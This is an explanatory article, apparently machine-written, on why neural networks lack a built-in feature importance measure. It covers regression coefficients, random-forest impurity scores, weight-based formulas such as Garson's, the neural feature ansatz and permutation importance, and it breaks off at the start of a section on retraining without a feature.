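# Why neural networks have no built-in feature importance measure, and what is used instead

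## Feature importance in regression and tree models

Feature importance is a score for how much one input, or feature, matters to a predictive model. A feature might be a column of a table, a pixel of a photograph or a piece of a word. A model is a rule with adjustable numbers that turns a list of feature values into a prediction, and training (or fitting) sets those numbers from examples with known answers. *Feature Importance in Supervised Training* (Heaton, 2018) describes an insurer that uses the face amount, the annual premium, the term and the applicant's age to predict which customers will let a policy lapse. The term might matter more to that prediction than the face amount, and importance scores measure the difference.

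Linear regressions and random forests, two of the standard models for tabular data, have a built-in measure of feature importance, because training them produces a score for every feature. Training a neural network produces no such scores, so anyone who wants to know what the network relies on has to run a separate procedure on the trained model. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, calls these procedures post-hoc.

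*Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) distinguishes between global and local importance. Global importance gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, while local importance scores the features separately for each case, so age may count heavily in one customer's prediction and hardly at all in the next one's. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) adds a distinction between importance to a model and importance in nature. A geneticist who ranks genes by their influence on a disease wants to understand the disease, whereas someone refused a loan wants to understand the bank's model, which may well ignore a feature that matters in the world because another column contains the same information. All of these are called feature importance, and *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) warns that different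 methods produce results with different interpretations, so choosing the right one still takes expert knowledge.

### Coefficients in a linear regression

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

prediction = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

Training sets the coefficients w and the constant b to bring the predictions as close as possible to the known answers. Each term contains only one feature, so its value is that feature's contribution to the prediction. In Molnar's *Example*, a regression of daily bicycle rentals has a temperature coefficient of 110.7 rentals per degree. *Explain Individual Predictions*, also by Molnar, covers one Thursday in January 2011, when the temperature was 1.6 degrees and the humidity was 51.8. Temperature added 177.6 rentals to that day's prediction, and humidity, with a coefficient of −17.4, subtracted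 about 902.

These are local importances that can be checked with a pocket calculator, but they need careful interpretation. The 902 rentals are the difference from a day with zero humidity, which does not occur in practice. Molnar advises comparing each contribution with the spread of the same feature's contributions over all the other days.

A bare coefficient does not work as a global importance score because its size depends on the feature's unit. Measuring temperature in tenths of a degree shrinks the coefficient to 11.07 but leaves every prediction the same. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, by the developers of the Python library scikit-learn, shows how misleading coefficients can be, using a model that predicts the logarithm of hourly wage from a 1985 US survey of 534 people. Union membership has the largest coefficient, at −0.117 for non-members,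 compared with 0.055 for a year of education and 0.035 for a year of work experience. But membership is a yes or a no, while experience in the survey runs from 0 to 55 years. The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, which measures how far the values typically lie from their average. With the survey's standard deviations, this gives about 0.43 for experience, 0.14 for education and less than 0.05 for union membership. Scornet's *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (2020) provides a theoretical basis for this scaling when the features are independent of one another. There is then only one way to divide up the variance that a linear model explains, and each feature's share is the square of its scaled coefficient.

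### Impurity in trees and forests

Each node in a decision tree compares one feature of a case with a threshold (is the temperature below 12 degrees?) and sends the case left or right. The case eventually reaches a leaf, whose label is the prediction. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each node, the algorithm tries different features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class proportions. It is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

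For example, a tree might start with ten cases, five of each class, which have a Gini impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. A split on feature A sends four cases of the first class and one of the second to the left, and one and four to the right. Each side has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the split lowers the average impurity by 0.18, which is added to A's importance. A second feature, B, then separates the classes perfectly on each side. Each of these two splits lowers impurity by 0.32, but only half the cases pass through it, so it adds half of that, 0.16, to B's importance. B's total is 0.32 and A's is 0.18, which add up to the initial impurity of 0.5.

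A random forest, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests* (2001), is a large collection of such trees that vote on the answer. In the usual version, each tree trains on a random resample of the data, and each node considers only a few randomly chosen features. Several hundred trees are too many to read, and Breiman called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretations of its mechanism. But feature importance can still be calculated much as it is for a single tree. Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, give the formula. A feature's importance is the drop in impurity at each node that splits on it, weighted by the share of cases that reach the node, summed within each tree and averaged over the trees. This is called mean decrease in impurity, or Gini importance. For a numerical target, variance replaces Gini impurity,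 and Scornet proves that a tree's scores then add up to the variance that the tree explains. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, say such measures are popular because they are simple and fast to compute.

Coefficients and impurity scores are different quantities, but both are by-products of training. Each coefficient or reduction in impurity belongs to a single feature, because each term of the regression contains one feature and each node of the tree splits on one feature.

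### Faults of the built-in scores

In the wage regression, age has a coefficient of −0.031, as if people earned less with every birthday. In the raw data wages rise with age. The oddity comes from collinearity, a correlation between features so strong that one can stand in for another. In the rows of the survey that scikit-learn prints, experience is exactly age minus years of education minus six, and the averages over the whole survey fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. Under such a rule one can raise the coefficient of age by any amount, lower those of experience and education by the same amount and adjust the constant, and no prediction changes. Almost nothing in the data settles which version comes out. When the developers refitted the model 25 times on different portions of the survey, some fits had a positive coefficient for experience and a negative one for age, and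 others had the reverse. Once they dropped age, the coefficient of experience settled down. (Collinearity is a problem well beyond regression, and has since become the subject of an impossibility proof.)

Correlated features also cause problems for importance scores in random forests. Louppe and colleagues consider one feature that determines the output and a second that is a slightly noisy copy of it. If both are available at every node, the trees always split on the first, and the copy gets a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant feature. If the trees pick features at random, the two score nearly the same.

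Features that act jointly cause a different problem, which the ten cases above can illustrate. Suppose B is a yes-or-no feature, and "yes" marks the first class on the left side of the tree but the second class on the right. B is useless alone, because its "yes" group holds four cases of each class and its "no" group holds one of each. Yet a tree that splits on B first and A second produces the same four groups and makes the same predictions. In that tree, A's score is the full 0.5 and B's is zero, whereas B had the larger share when the tree split on A first. The order can depend on which features are randomly drawn as candidates for the first split. Scornet proves that this happens in general when the target is a product of features, and concludes that the score is ill-defined in that case unless it is averaged over many trees.

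The best-known fault of Gini importance is a bias towards features with many possible values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated datasets of 120 cases with two classes and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first experiment, each case was assigned to a class at random with equal probability, so all five features should have scored alike. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance was higher on average for the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second experiment, the two-category feature was informative, with a 30 percent chance of one class in one category and a 70 percent chance in the other. Its average importance was only slightly higher than in the first experiment, too low to set it apart from the other features.

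The bias toward features with many categories comes from the search for the best split. A feature with k categories can divide the cases in 2^(k−1) − 1 ways, which is one way for two categories and more than half a million for twenty. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and the best of many useless splits looks better than a single useless split, just as a researcher who runs enough statistical tests will eventually find a significant result. Standard forests also resample the data with replacement, which increases the bias. Strobl and colleagues recommend sampling without replacement and using trees that choose features by a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. In the second experiment, this lowered the error rate from 40 percent to 34, so the bias had harmed the forest's predictions as well as its importance scores.

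Computing the score from the training data can also inflate it. Scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* adds a column of random numbers to the Titanic passenger list and trains a forest to predict who survived. The forest gets every training case right and 81 percent of the held-out ones, and it ranks the random numbers among its most important features. Permutation importance, computed by shuffling the same column in the held-out data, gives it a score near zero. Scornet's analysis explains the inflation. In fully grown trees, the scores add up to the variance of the signal plus the variance of the noise, so the noise variance has to be attributed to some of the features. He advises never taking importances from such trees.

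To correct this bias, *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) computes the score on cases that each tree did not train on, and Nembrini and colleagues offer a correction that is almost as fast to compute as the original score. However, *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence of the same bias in other tree-based models, and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) still treats it as a known defect that needs a remedy.

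### A small neural network

A neural network is also a rule with adjustable numbers, called weights, but it works in layers. Hidden units sit between the inputs and the output. Each one multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce. Without the nonlinear function, the network would be equivalent to a linear regression. Researchers often call hidden units features too, but "internal features" is a safer name because they are not inputs.

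Training a neural network usually starts from random weights. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight moved a little. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. A tree also improves step by step, but whereas a step of gradient descent can change every weight in the network at once, each step in a tree uses a single feature, so the improvement can easily be credited to that feature.

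The following network is small enough to work out by hand. It has four hidden units and two features, x1 and x2, which are independent and uniform between −4 and 4. The last two columns give the calculation for x1 = −3 and x2 = 2.

| Hidden unit | Output weight | Value | Value times weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(−x1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x2) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

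The output is 4. The first two units together give the distance of x1 from zero, and the other two give half of x2, so the network computes |x1| + 0.5·x2. Each hidden unit here takes in only one feature, whereas in most networks each hidden unit mixes many.

Suppose we fit a linear regression and a random forest to many recorded inputs and outputs of this network. The regression gives x2 a coefficient of 0.5 and x1 a coefficient of about zero, because |x1| is a symmetrical V and the best straight line through it is flat. The forest can fit the V. Because the function is a sum of |x1| and 0.5·x2 and the inputs are independent, Scornet's theorem shows that each feature's impurity score approaches the variance of its own term, given enough data and trees that are deep enough but not fully grown. That variance is 16/12 for |x1| and 0.25 × 64/12 for 0.5·x2, which is 4/3 in both cases. So x1 has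 almost no importance by the regression's built-in measure, but the same importance as x2 by the forest's. Each measure is accurate for its own model, but neither comes from the network, which has only its weights after training. Heaton holds that the weights leading out of each input are enough to gauge its importance.

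## Reading importance from network weights, and why it fails (from 1991)

Long before Heaton's paper, Garson published a formula for measuring an input's importance by the weights leading out of it, in *Interpreting neural network connection weights* (1991). Researchers still use it. The method is appealing because the weights are available as soon as training ends, like the coefficients of a regression, and the calculation needs no data. But a network's predictions do not determine its weights. Two networks can give the same output for every case and have very different weights, so a score computed from the weights can rank the inputs in opposite orders in the two networks. This is the main reason, though not the only one, why neural networks have no built-in measure of feature importance.

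### Garson's formula and connection weights

In a network with one hidden layer, every path from an input to the output runs through one hidden unit. The path therefore has two weights: an input weight, which leads into the unit, and an output weight, which leads out of it. Garson's formula divides each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their input weights. It multiplies these shares by the absolute size of the unit's output weight, adds up the results for each input and converts the totals to percentages. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j, and vⱼ is the output weight of unit j, the total for input i is

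Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wᵢⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + … + |wₙⱼ|)

*Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* applies this version to a network with six inputs that models how acid breaks down plant matter. The calculation is easier for the example network because each hidden unit has only one input, which gets all of that unit's contribution. x1 gets 1 from each of its two units, for a total of 2, and x2 gets 0.5 from each of its two, for a total of 1. Garson's formula therefore gives x1 an importance of 67 percent and x2 33 percent.

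Olden and Jackson proposed the connection-weight method in 2002. It multiplies the two weights on each path and adds up the products with their signs:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for an R implementation of the method, lists keeping the signs of the weights as an advantage. If one path from an input pushes the output up and another pushes it down, the two products cancel, whereas Garson's formula counts both in full. In the example network, the products for x2 are 1 × 0.5 and −1 × −0.5, which add up to 1, and the products for x1 are 1 × 1 and −1 × 1, which add up to zero. Yet the output changes twice as fast with x1 as with x2. The method adds the two x1 paths as if both were active together, but only one of the two units is active at a time, so their opposite effects never cancel.

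Summing the products of connection weights makes more sense for a network without nonlinear functions. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020) show in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* that the sums are then exactly the coefficients of the linear regression to which the network reduces. The example network is not linear, but its hidden units come in mirrored pairs, and the scores of 0 and 1 are twice the coefficients of the regression we fitted to its outputs. The connection weights method misses the V-shaped effect of x1 for the same reason the regression does.

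### Two simulations with opposite results

A comparison of eight methods for ranking inputs, published in an ecology journal in 2003, used a real dataset, so nobody knew the correct ranking. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, simulated data from numerical relationships they had defined, so they knew the correct ranking. The similarity between the true and estimated rankings averaged 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the few most important inputs or none. Garson's formula performed worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

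*How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (Fischer, 2015), a simulation study in the same journal, found the opposite result, with Garson's formula doing better than connection weights in every simulated sample. Fischer argues that most earlier comparisons shared methodological shortcomings.

The formulas suggest how both results could be right. If the simulated relationships are straight lines, a trained network may represent one of them by several paths that partly cancel, with products of 3 and −2, say. The connection-weight method then gives the correct net effect of 1, while Garson's formula counts both paths toward the input's importance. If the relationships are curved, an input with a strong effect can have a rising slope in one region and a falling slope in another, so that its connection weights cancel even though its effects do not, as happened with x1. Absolute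 values do better in that case. Fischer's full title refers to the contributions of inputs to a network's "nonlinear regression function", which fits this reading. The explanation is still an inference from the algebra, and the two studies may also have defined true importance differently.

*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) tested a procedure that does not use the network's weights. It replaced each input in turn with random values and measured how much the network's predictions worsened. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, the procedure ranked the inputs in the correct order on every dataset and did at least as well as connection weights.

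Researchers still use the weight formulas despite these problems. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* states that no importance method for neural networks is "considered gold standard" but uses connection weights to rank genes. *engGNN* (2026) extends the same method to networks that classify diseases from molecular data. It first rescales every input to the same spread, since weights depend on units just as regression coefficients do. *Normalization Influence* criticises Garson's formula and its relatives for ignoring this scaling. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) recommends Garson's method because it needs no additional training, but prints a formula with squared weights that differs from the one above.

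That is one of several formulas that go by Garson's name. According to *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, the original left out the output weights and a later modification added them. Mendez and colleagues include them but divide by a total that contains the same output weight, which cancels it out. Their version gives each of the two inputs in the example network an importance of 50 percent.

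### Different weights, same predictions

If the input to a ReLU unit grows tenfold, its output grows tenfold too. We can therefore multiply the input weights of the two x1 units by 10 and divide their output weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. At x1 = −3, the active unit outputs 30 instead of 3, and its output weight of 0.1 turns this back into 3. But in Garson's formula, each of these units now contributes only 0.1 to the importance of x1, so x1's share falls from 67 to 17 percent and x2's rises to 83 percent.

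Connection weights survive this change, because the product of the two weights on each path stays the same. They do not survive the next one. As long as x1 lies between −4 and 4, x1 + 5 is positive and a ReLU unit passes it on unchanged, so

|x1| = 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + 5) + 5

By the same trick, 0.5·x2 equals 0.5·ReLU(x2 + 5) − 2.5. A network with these three hidden units makes the same prediction as the original for every input in the range. Its connection weights are 2 − 1 = 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, so x1, which had no importance by this measure in the original network, now ranks above x2.

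| Weights of the example network | Garson, with output weights (x1, x2) | Garson, as in Mendez and colleagues (x1, x2) | Connection weights (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67%, 33% | 50%, 50% | 0, 1 |
| x1 units rescaled by 10 | 17%, 83% | 50%, 50% | 0, 1 |
| Three units with constants | 86%, 14% | 67%, 33% | 1, 0.5 |

The version in Mendez and colleagues is unaffected by rescaling, but it counts every hidden unit equally, even one that hardly affects the prediction because its output weight is close to zero.

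On a forum for users of the SAS statistics software, rboire planned to add up the absolute input weights of each variable and divide by the total. A SAS employee advised against it because "you can have completely different sets of weights producing the same model". Deep networks have even more of these equivalent sets of weights. *Learning the identity* (2026) describes the case of two adjacent layers with no nonlinear function between them, where multiplying all the weights of one layer by any positive number c and dividing those of the next by c leaves the output unchanged.

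A neural network can always make the same predictions with different weights, even when its inputs are independent and the data unlimited. A regression can do this only when its features are collinear, like age, education and experience in the wage survey.

### Problems that remain when the weights are fixed

Even if each function had one agreed set of weights, a single score per input would be hard to define. In a regression, one more degree of temperature adds the same number of rentals on any day. In the example network, a small increase in x1 raises the output when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative. A signed score averages these effects to zero, and an unsigned score loses the direction. Larger networks have many hidden units that switch on and off at different points, and both the size and the sign of the slope can change at each one. Doug, a contributor to the SAS forum,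 makes the same point about data, that a variable may be important near one case and uninformative near another. The slope at one particular case is easy to compute, and many methods for explaining single predictions start from it.

Inputs can also act jointly. Take a model that computes x1·x2, and a case where x1 is 2 and x2 is 3. The prediction is 6. Setting x1 to zero removes all 6, and so does setting x2 to zero, so the two removal effects add up to 12, twice as much as there was to remove. In a linear regression the removal effects add up exactly, because each term contains one feature. Here the 6 belongs to the pair, and splitting it takes a rule from outside the model. (The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives 3 to each.)

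The weights offer no help with the split. Two hidden units that square their input are enough to build the product:

x1·x2 = ¼·(x1 + x2)² − ¼·(x1 − x2)²

The connection weight scores for this network are ¼ − ¼ = 0 for x1 and ¼ + ¼ = ½ for x2, although the two inputs play the same role in the function. Replacing (x1 − x2)² with (x2 − x1)² in the second unit swaps the two scores without changing the network's output.

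Decision trees avoid these difficulties partly because training leaves a record of which feature produced each improvement. One could try to keep a similar record for gradient descent. A very small step lowers the error by about the step size times the sum of the squared slopes of the error with respect to each weight, so every weight has a definite share of the improvement. An input weight's share could be credited to its input. But the weights further in don't belong to any particular input, and there are far more of them. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained networks on 121 tabular datasets with about 29 inputs on average. Such a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each has about 30,000 weights leading out of the inputs and 4.2 million between the hidden layers.

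Rebelo de Sá, in *Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks*, uses only the first group of weights. The method tracks how much each input weight varies during training and combines this with its final value, assuming that the weights of important features change more. It produces a score during training, which is as close to a built-in measure as weight-based methods get, but it ignores the contributions of all the other weights.

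For photographs and text there is a further difficulty, which has nothing to do with weights as such. In a table, the fourth column is the applicant's age for every applicant. A pixel in a given row and column may show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, and the fifth word of a sentence can be anything. A global score for that pixel or that position averages over unrelated things. Importance then has to be worked out for each prediction separately, which rules out any fixed set of weights as the answer. (Language models also compute attention weights, which are new for every text, and whether those measure importance is a separate dispute.)

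### Evidence that weights can track importance

However, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in experiments that the first-layer weights of trained networks often match a measure of how strongly each input affects the output. The comparison is between two tables of numbers, each with one row and one column per input.

One of these tables comes from the weights. If W is the matrix of input weights, with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input, the table is W'W, where W' is W with its rows and columns swapped. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squares of the weights leading out of one input, which is the natural way to make Heaton's suggestion precise. The off-diagonal entry for two inputs is the sum, over all hidden units, of the products of their weights. It is large when many units combine the two inputs in the same way.

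The other table is the average gradient outer product, which uses no weights, only the network's response to its inputs. For one training case, take the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input, and multiply every slope by every other slope. Then average these products over all the training cases:

AGOP = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x)·∇f(x)'

Each diagonal entry is the average squared slope for one input. Pasternak (2025) calls this number the input's "importance" in *K-Inverse-RFM*. If the output never responds to an input, that input's entire row and column are zero, including the diagonal entry.

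The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer) is the conjecture that the two tables are proportional in trained networks. The 2022 version uses the AGOP unadjusted, and later versions raise it to some power, often one half. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the conjecture on CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The correlation between the two tables was 0.993 for networks that detect a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. On the 121 tabular datasets, where they compared the tables layer by layer, the median correlation was above 0.85.

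The diagonals helped show what a network had learned. One network decided with 90.79 percent accuracy whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Both diagonals highlighted the eyes. Pasting one person's lips into all the test photographs reduced accuracy by only 3.66 percent, while pasting one person's eyes into them reduced it by 27.22 percent. Another network had to tell planes from trucks in pictures with a small star in the upper left corner, black for planes and gold for trucks. Its diagonal highlighted only the star. In both cases the informative pixels are in much the same place in every picture, so a global score makes sense.

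The example network shows how such a match can arise. With its original weights, W'W has 1² + (−1)² = 2 on the diagonal for each input and zeros elsewhere, so it does not distinguish between x1 and x2. Now suppose we rescale each hidden unit so that its input and output weights have equal magnitude. The x1 units need no change. The x2 units have an input weight of magnitude 1 and an output weight of magnitude 0.5, and both become √0.5, or about 0.71. The diagonal of W'W is now 2 for x1 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for x2.

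The slope of the output is either 1 or −1 for x1 and 0.5 everywhere for x2, so the diagonal of the AGOP holds the average squared slopes, 1 and 0.25. The off-diagonal entries are zero because the product of the two slopes is 0.5 in half of the cases and −0.5 in the other half. The square root of the AGOP has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, which is exactly half of W'W. With balanced weights, the network therefore satisfies the ansatz with a power of one half, and x1 ranks first in both the AGOP and W'W.

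### Why training selects such weights

Nothing in the architecture requires balanced weights. Multiplying the input weights of the x1 units by 10 and dividing their output weights by 10 would make x1's diagonal entry in W'W 200, without changing the predictions or the AGOP. If the tables match after training, training must have produced weights that make them match.

Gradient descent balances a hidden unit's input and output weights by itself if they start out small. In a unit with one input weight w and one output weight v, increasing w by a small percentage and lowering v by the same percentage doesn't change the predictions or the error E, so w·∂E/∂w and v·∂E/∂v are equal. When training moves each weight in tiny steps against its slope, w² changes at a rate of −2w·∂E/∂w and v² at a rate of −2v·∂E/∂v, so the difference between the two squares keeps its starting value. If that value is close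 to zero, a unit that ends up with large weights has an input weight and an output weight of nearly the same size.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of all the squared weights, has the same effect from any starting point. For the x2 units, weights of 1 and 0.5 give a penalty of 1.25 per unit, while balanced weights with the same product give 1. For an x1 unit with weights of 10 and 0.1, the penalty is 100.01, against 2 when balanced. Both sets of weights give the same predictions, so the penalty leads training to the balanced ones.

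In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved this for networks without nonlinear functions. If the network's L layers of weights start out balanced and training takes infinitely small steps, W'W equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L throughout training. With weight decay of strength λ, an initial imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t. In one experiment with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the similarity between W'W and the fifth root of the AGOP rose from 0.915 to 1.000.

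The power matters for anyone who reads W'W as a list of scores, because the ratio between scores depends on the network's depth as well as the inputs. For example, a linear network with two outputs, x1 and 0.5·x2, has an AGOP with 1 and 0.25 on the diagonal. With balanced weights, x2 gets half the score of x1 if the network has two layers, and 76 percent if it has five, even though the function is the same. The order of the inputs does not change here.

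Changes to training can also break the match. In one experiment on CelebA, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses, keeping the first layer of one frozen at its random starting weights. Both fitted the training data equally well. In the fully trained network, the diagonal of W'W came to resemble a pair of glasses. In the other it stayed random, because only the later layers were trained. The network with the frozen layer made more mistakes on new photographs, but it still used its inputs, and its input weights did not show which ones. Rebelo de Sá's method would find no variation in any of those weights.

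*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) similarly found that, for hidden units, large weights did not always go with a large contribution to performance. The correlation rose when the network had more units than it needed, and it was high under regularisation, the family of penalties that includes weight decay. The weights also depend on noise in training, which arises because gradient descent usually estimates its slopes from small random batches of data. *Learning the identity* describes how, without weight decay, this noise favours layers whose gradients have equal average squared size. This condition differs from equal weights, so the same function can end up with a different W'W under a different training procedure.

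*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the two tables can differ. It considers targets that depend on a single direction, meaning one weighted sum of the inputs. Every network that fits such a target exactly has the same AGOP, but its hidden units may or may not point in that direction. Gradient descent tends to produce units that do, which the AGOP cannot show because it depends only on the function the network computes.

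### Where the match breaks down

Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample that closely resembles the example network. It computes ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly around zero, and needs only two hidden units. W'W has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ off it, because both slopes are 1 in a quarter of the cases. Raising the AGOP to a power never removes the off-diagonal entries, so the ansatz fails for every power. The diagonals of both matrices do indicate that the two inputs matter equally. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights of 1 and 1 and an output weight of zero makes W'W exactly proportional to the AGOP, even though that unit has no effect on the network's output.

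The power can also depend on how the network represents its function. If the single unit 0.5·ReLU(x2 + 5) replaces the two x2 units of the example network, the diagonal entries of W'W are 2 and 0.5 when the weights are balanced. W'W is then proportional to the AGOP itself rather than to its square root.

Disagreement about the diagonal is more serious, since the diagonal holds the importance scores. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example with the target 0.02·x1·x2 + x3·x4, where the four inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in all but about one in 100,000 cases. With those inputs, the slope is 0.02 for x1 and x2 but zero for x3 and x4, because each of these is multiplied by the other, which is 0. Average slopes therefore rank x1 and x2 as more important. But to get the rare cases right, the network needs much larger weights on x3 and x4.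 After training, the similarity between the AGOP and W'W was below 0.068 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In this example, the scores from the weights reflect what the network is able to respond to, while those from the slopes reflect what moves its output in a typical case.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a formula that does hold for W'W, at least once training with weight decay has converged. At that point, the pull of the penalty on each weight exactly offsets the pull of the training error. It follows that the diagonal entry for input j is

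(W'W)ⱼⱼ = −(1/(Nλ)) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ · ∂Eᵢ/∂xⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the value of the input in training case i and Eᵢ is the error on that case. In the constructed example, the full version of this formula had a similarity of 0.994 with W'W. It was also generally closer than the AGOP in networks trained on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, though only towards the end of training. The paper explains why the ansatz usually holds all the same. For a class of simpler models, the formula and the AGOP are sums of the same terms with somewhat different weightings, and in a test on arithmetic problems the weightings were nearly proportional. As a measure of importance, however, the exact formula is harder to interpret than the AGOP, because it involves the slope of the training error and not that of the prediction.

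*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a mismatch without a specially constructed dataset. Its ReLU networks were trained with polar updates, which are equally large in every direction they affect. The directions that mattered to the target accounted for 83 to 90 percent of the AGOP but only 29 to 50 percent of the squared weights, whereas the shares would be equal under strict proportionality. The comparison did not include the square root of the AGOP, which is more evenly spread and would probably have matched the squared weights more closely.

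Even if the two tables matched perfectly, they would not explain any single prediction, because both are global, or show the direction of an effect, because squaring removes it. The diagonal also doesn't show how inputs work together. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues studied addition modulo 61, in which the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 61, in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). Each of the two numbers enters as 61 inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The square root of the AGOP of a fully trained model has the same number all along its diagonal, so all 122 inputs score alike. Everything the model has learned about addition is in the striped pattern off the diagonal, which networks trained on the problem also develop in their weights.

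A steep slope also doesn't imply a large effect. Tansley and colleagues consider functions such as 0.1·cos(100·x1) + x2. Changing x1 can never change the output by more than 0.2, but the output oscillates so fast with x1 that its average squared slope is about 50, compared with 1 for x2. In the example network, the random forest gave x1 and x2 equal importance because their terms have the same variance. The AGOP gives a ratio of four to one, and balanced weights give two to one.

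A user who wants average squared slopes can compute them from the model's responses, and would have to do so anyway to check that the weights match them. The calculation works for any model whose output has slopes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied it to kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new case with the training cases and have no hidden layers. Their recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, computes its AGOP, uses it to stretch the important directions of the data and shrink the others, and repeats. On 12 CelebA tasks, the dominant pattern in its AGOP table had a correlation above 0.99 with the one in a neural network's W'W. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that for some targets the AGOP already identifies the relevant directions after the first fit, when the predictions are still crude.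 *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists applications to tabular data and to monitoring and steering AI models.

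## Shuffling or removing an input (from 2001)

To test whether a network uses an input, one can replace the input with something uninformative and measure how much worse the predictions get. This doesn't require the network's weights. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* used random values as the replacement, but the best-known version is older and comes from Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests. Similar tests, which added noise to a neural network's inputs one at a time, go back at least to 1997, according to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018).

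### Permutation importance

Permutation importance requires a trained model and some cases with known answers, preferably cases held out of training. The first step is to measure the model's average error on these cases. The second is to shuffle one column, so that each case gets that feature's value from some other case, and to measure the error again. The column still contains the same values, but they no longer have anything to do with the answers. The importance of feature j is the rise in error:

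Iⱼ = (average error with column j shuffled) − (average error with the original data)

The column then goes back to its original order, and the next one gets the same treatment. The model itself never changes.

Breiman reported the percentage rise in wrong classifications on the cases that each tree had not trained on. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that vote alone was wrong 4.3 percent of the time, about as often as one trained on all 16.

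Fisher and colleagues extended the idea to any model and called the measure model reliance. They divide the error after shuffling by the original error, so a score of 2 means the error doubles and a score of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Because a single random shuffle gives a slightly different result each time, they instead average over all pairs of cases, taking the feature from one case and everything else from the other.

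For the example network, suppose the correct answers are exactly |x1| + 0.5·x2. The original error is then zero, so the ratio is undefined and we need the difference. Shuffling replaces x1 with x1′, the value from another case. The term 0.5·x2 is the same before and after, so the average squared error is

average of (|x1′| − |x1|)² = 2 × 16/12 = 8/3

because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. For x2 it is

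average of (0.5·x2′ − 0.5·x2)² = 2 × 0.25 × 64/12 = 8/3

The two inputs tie, as they did in the random forest, but their scores are exactly twice as high. Rescaling the hidden units or switching to the version with three units doesn't change the scores, because the predictions stay the same.

### Training again without the feature

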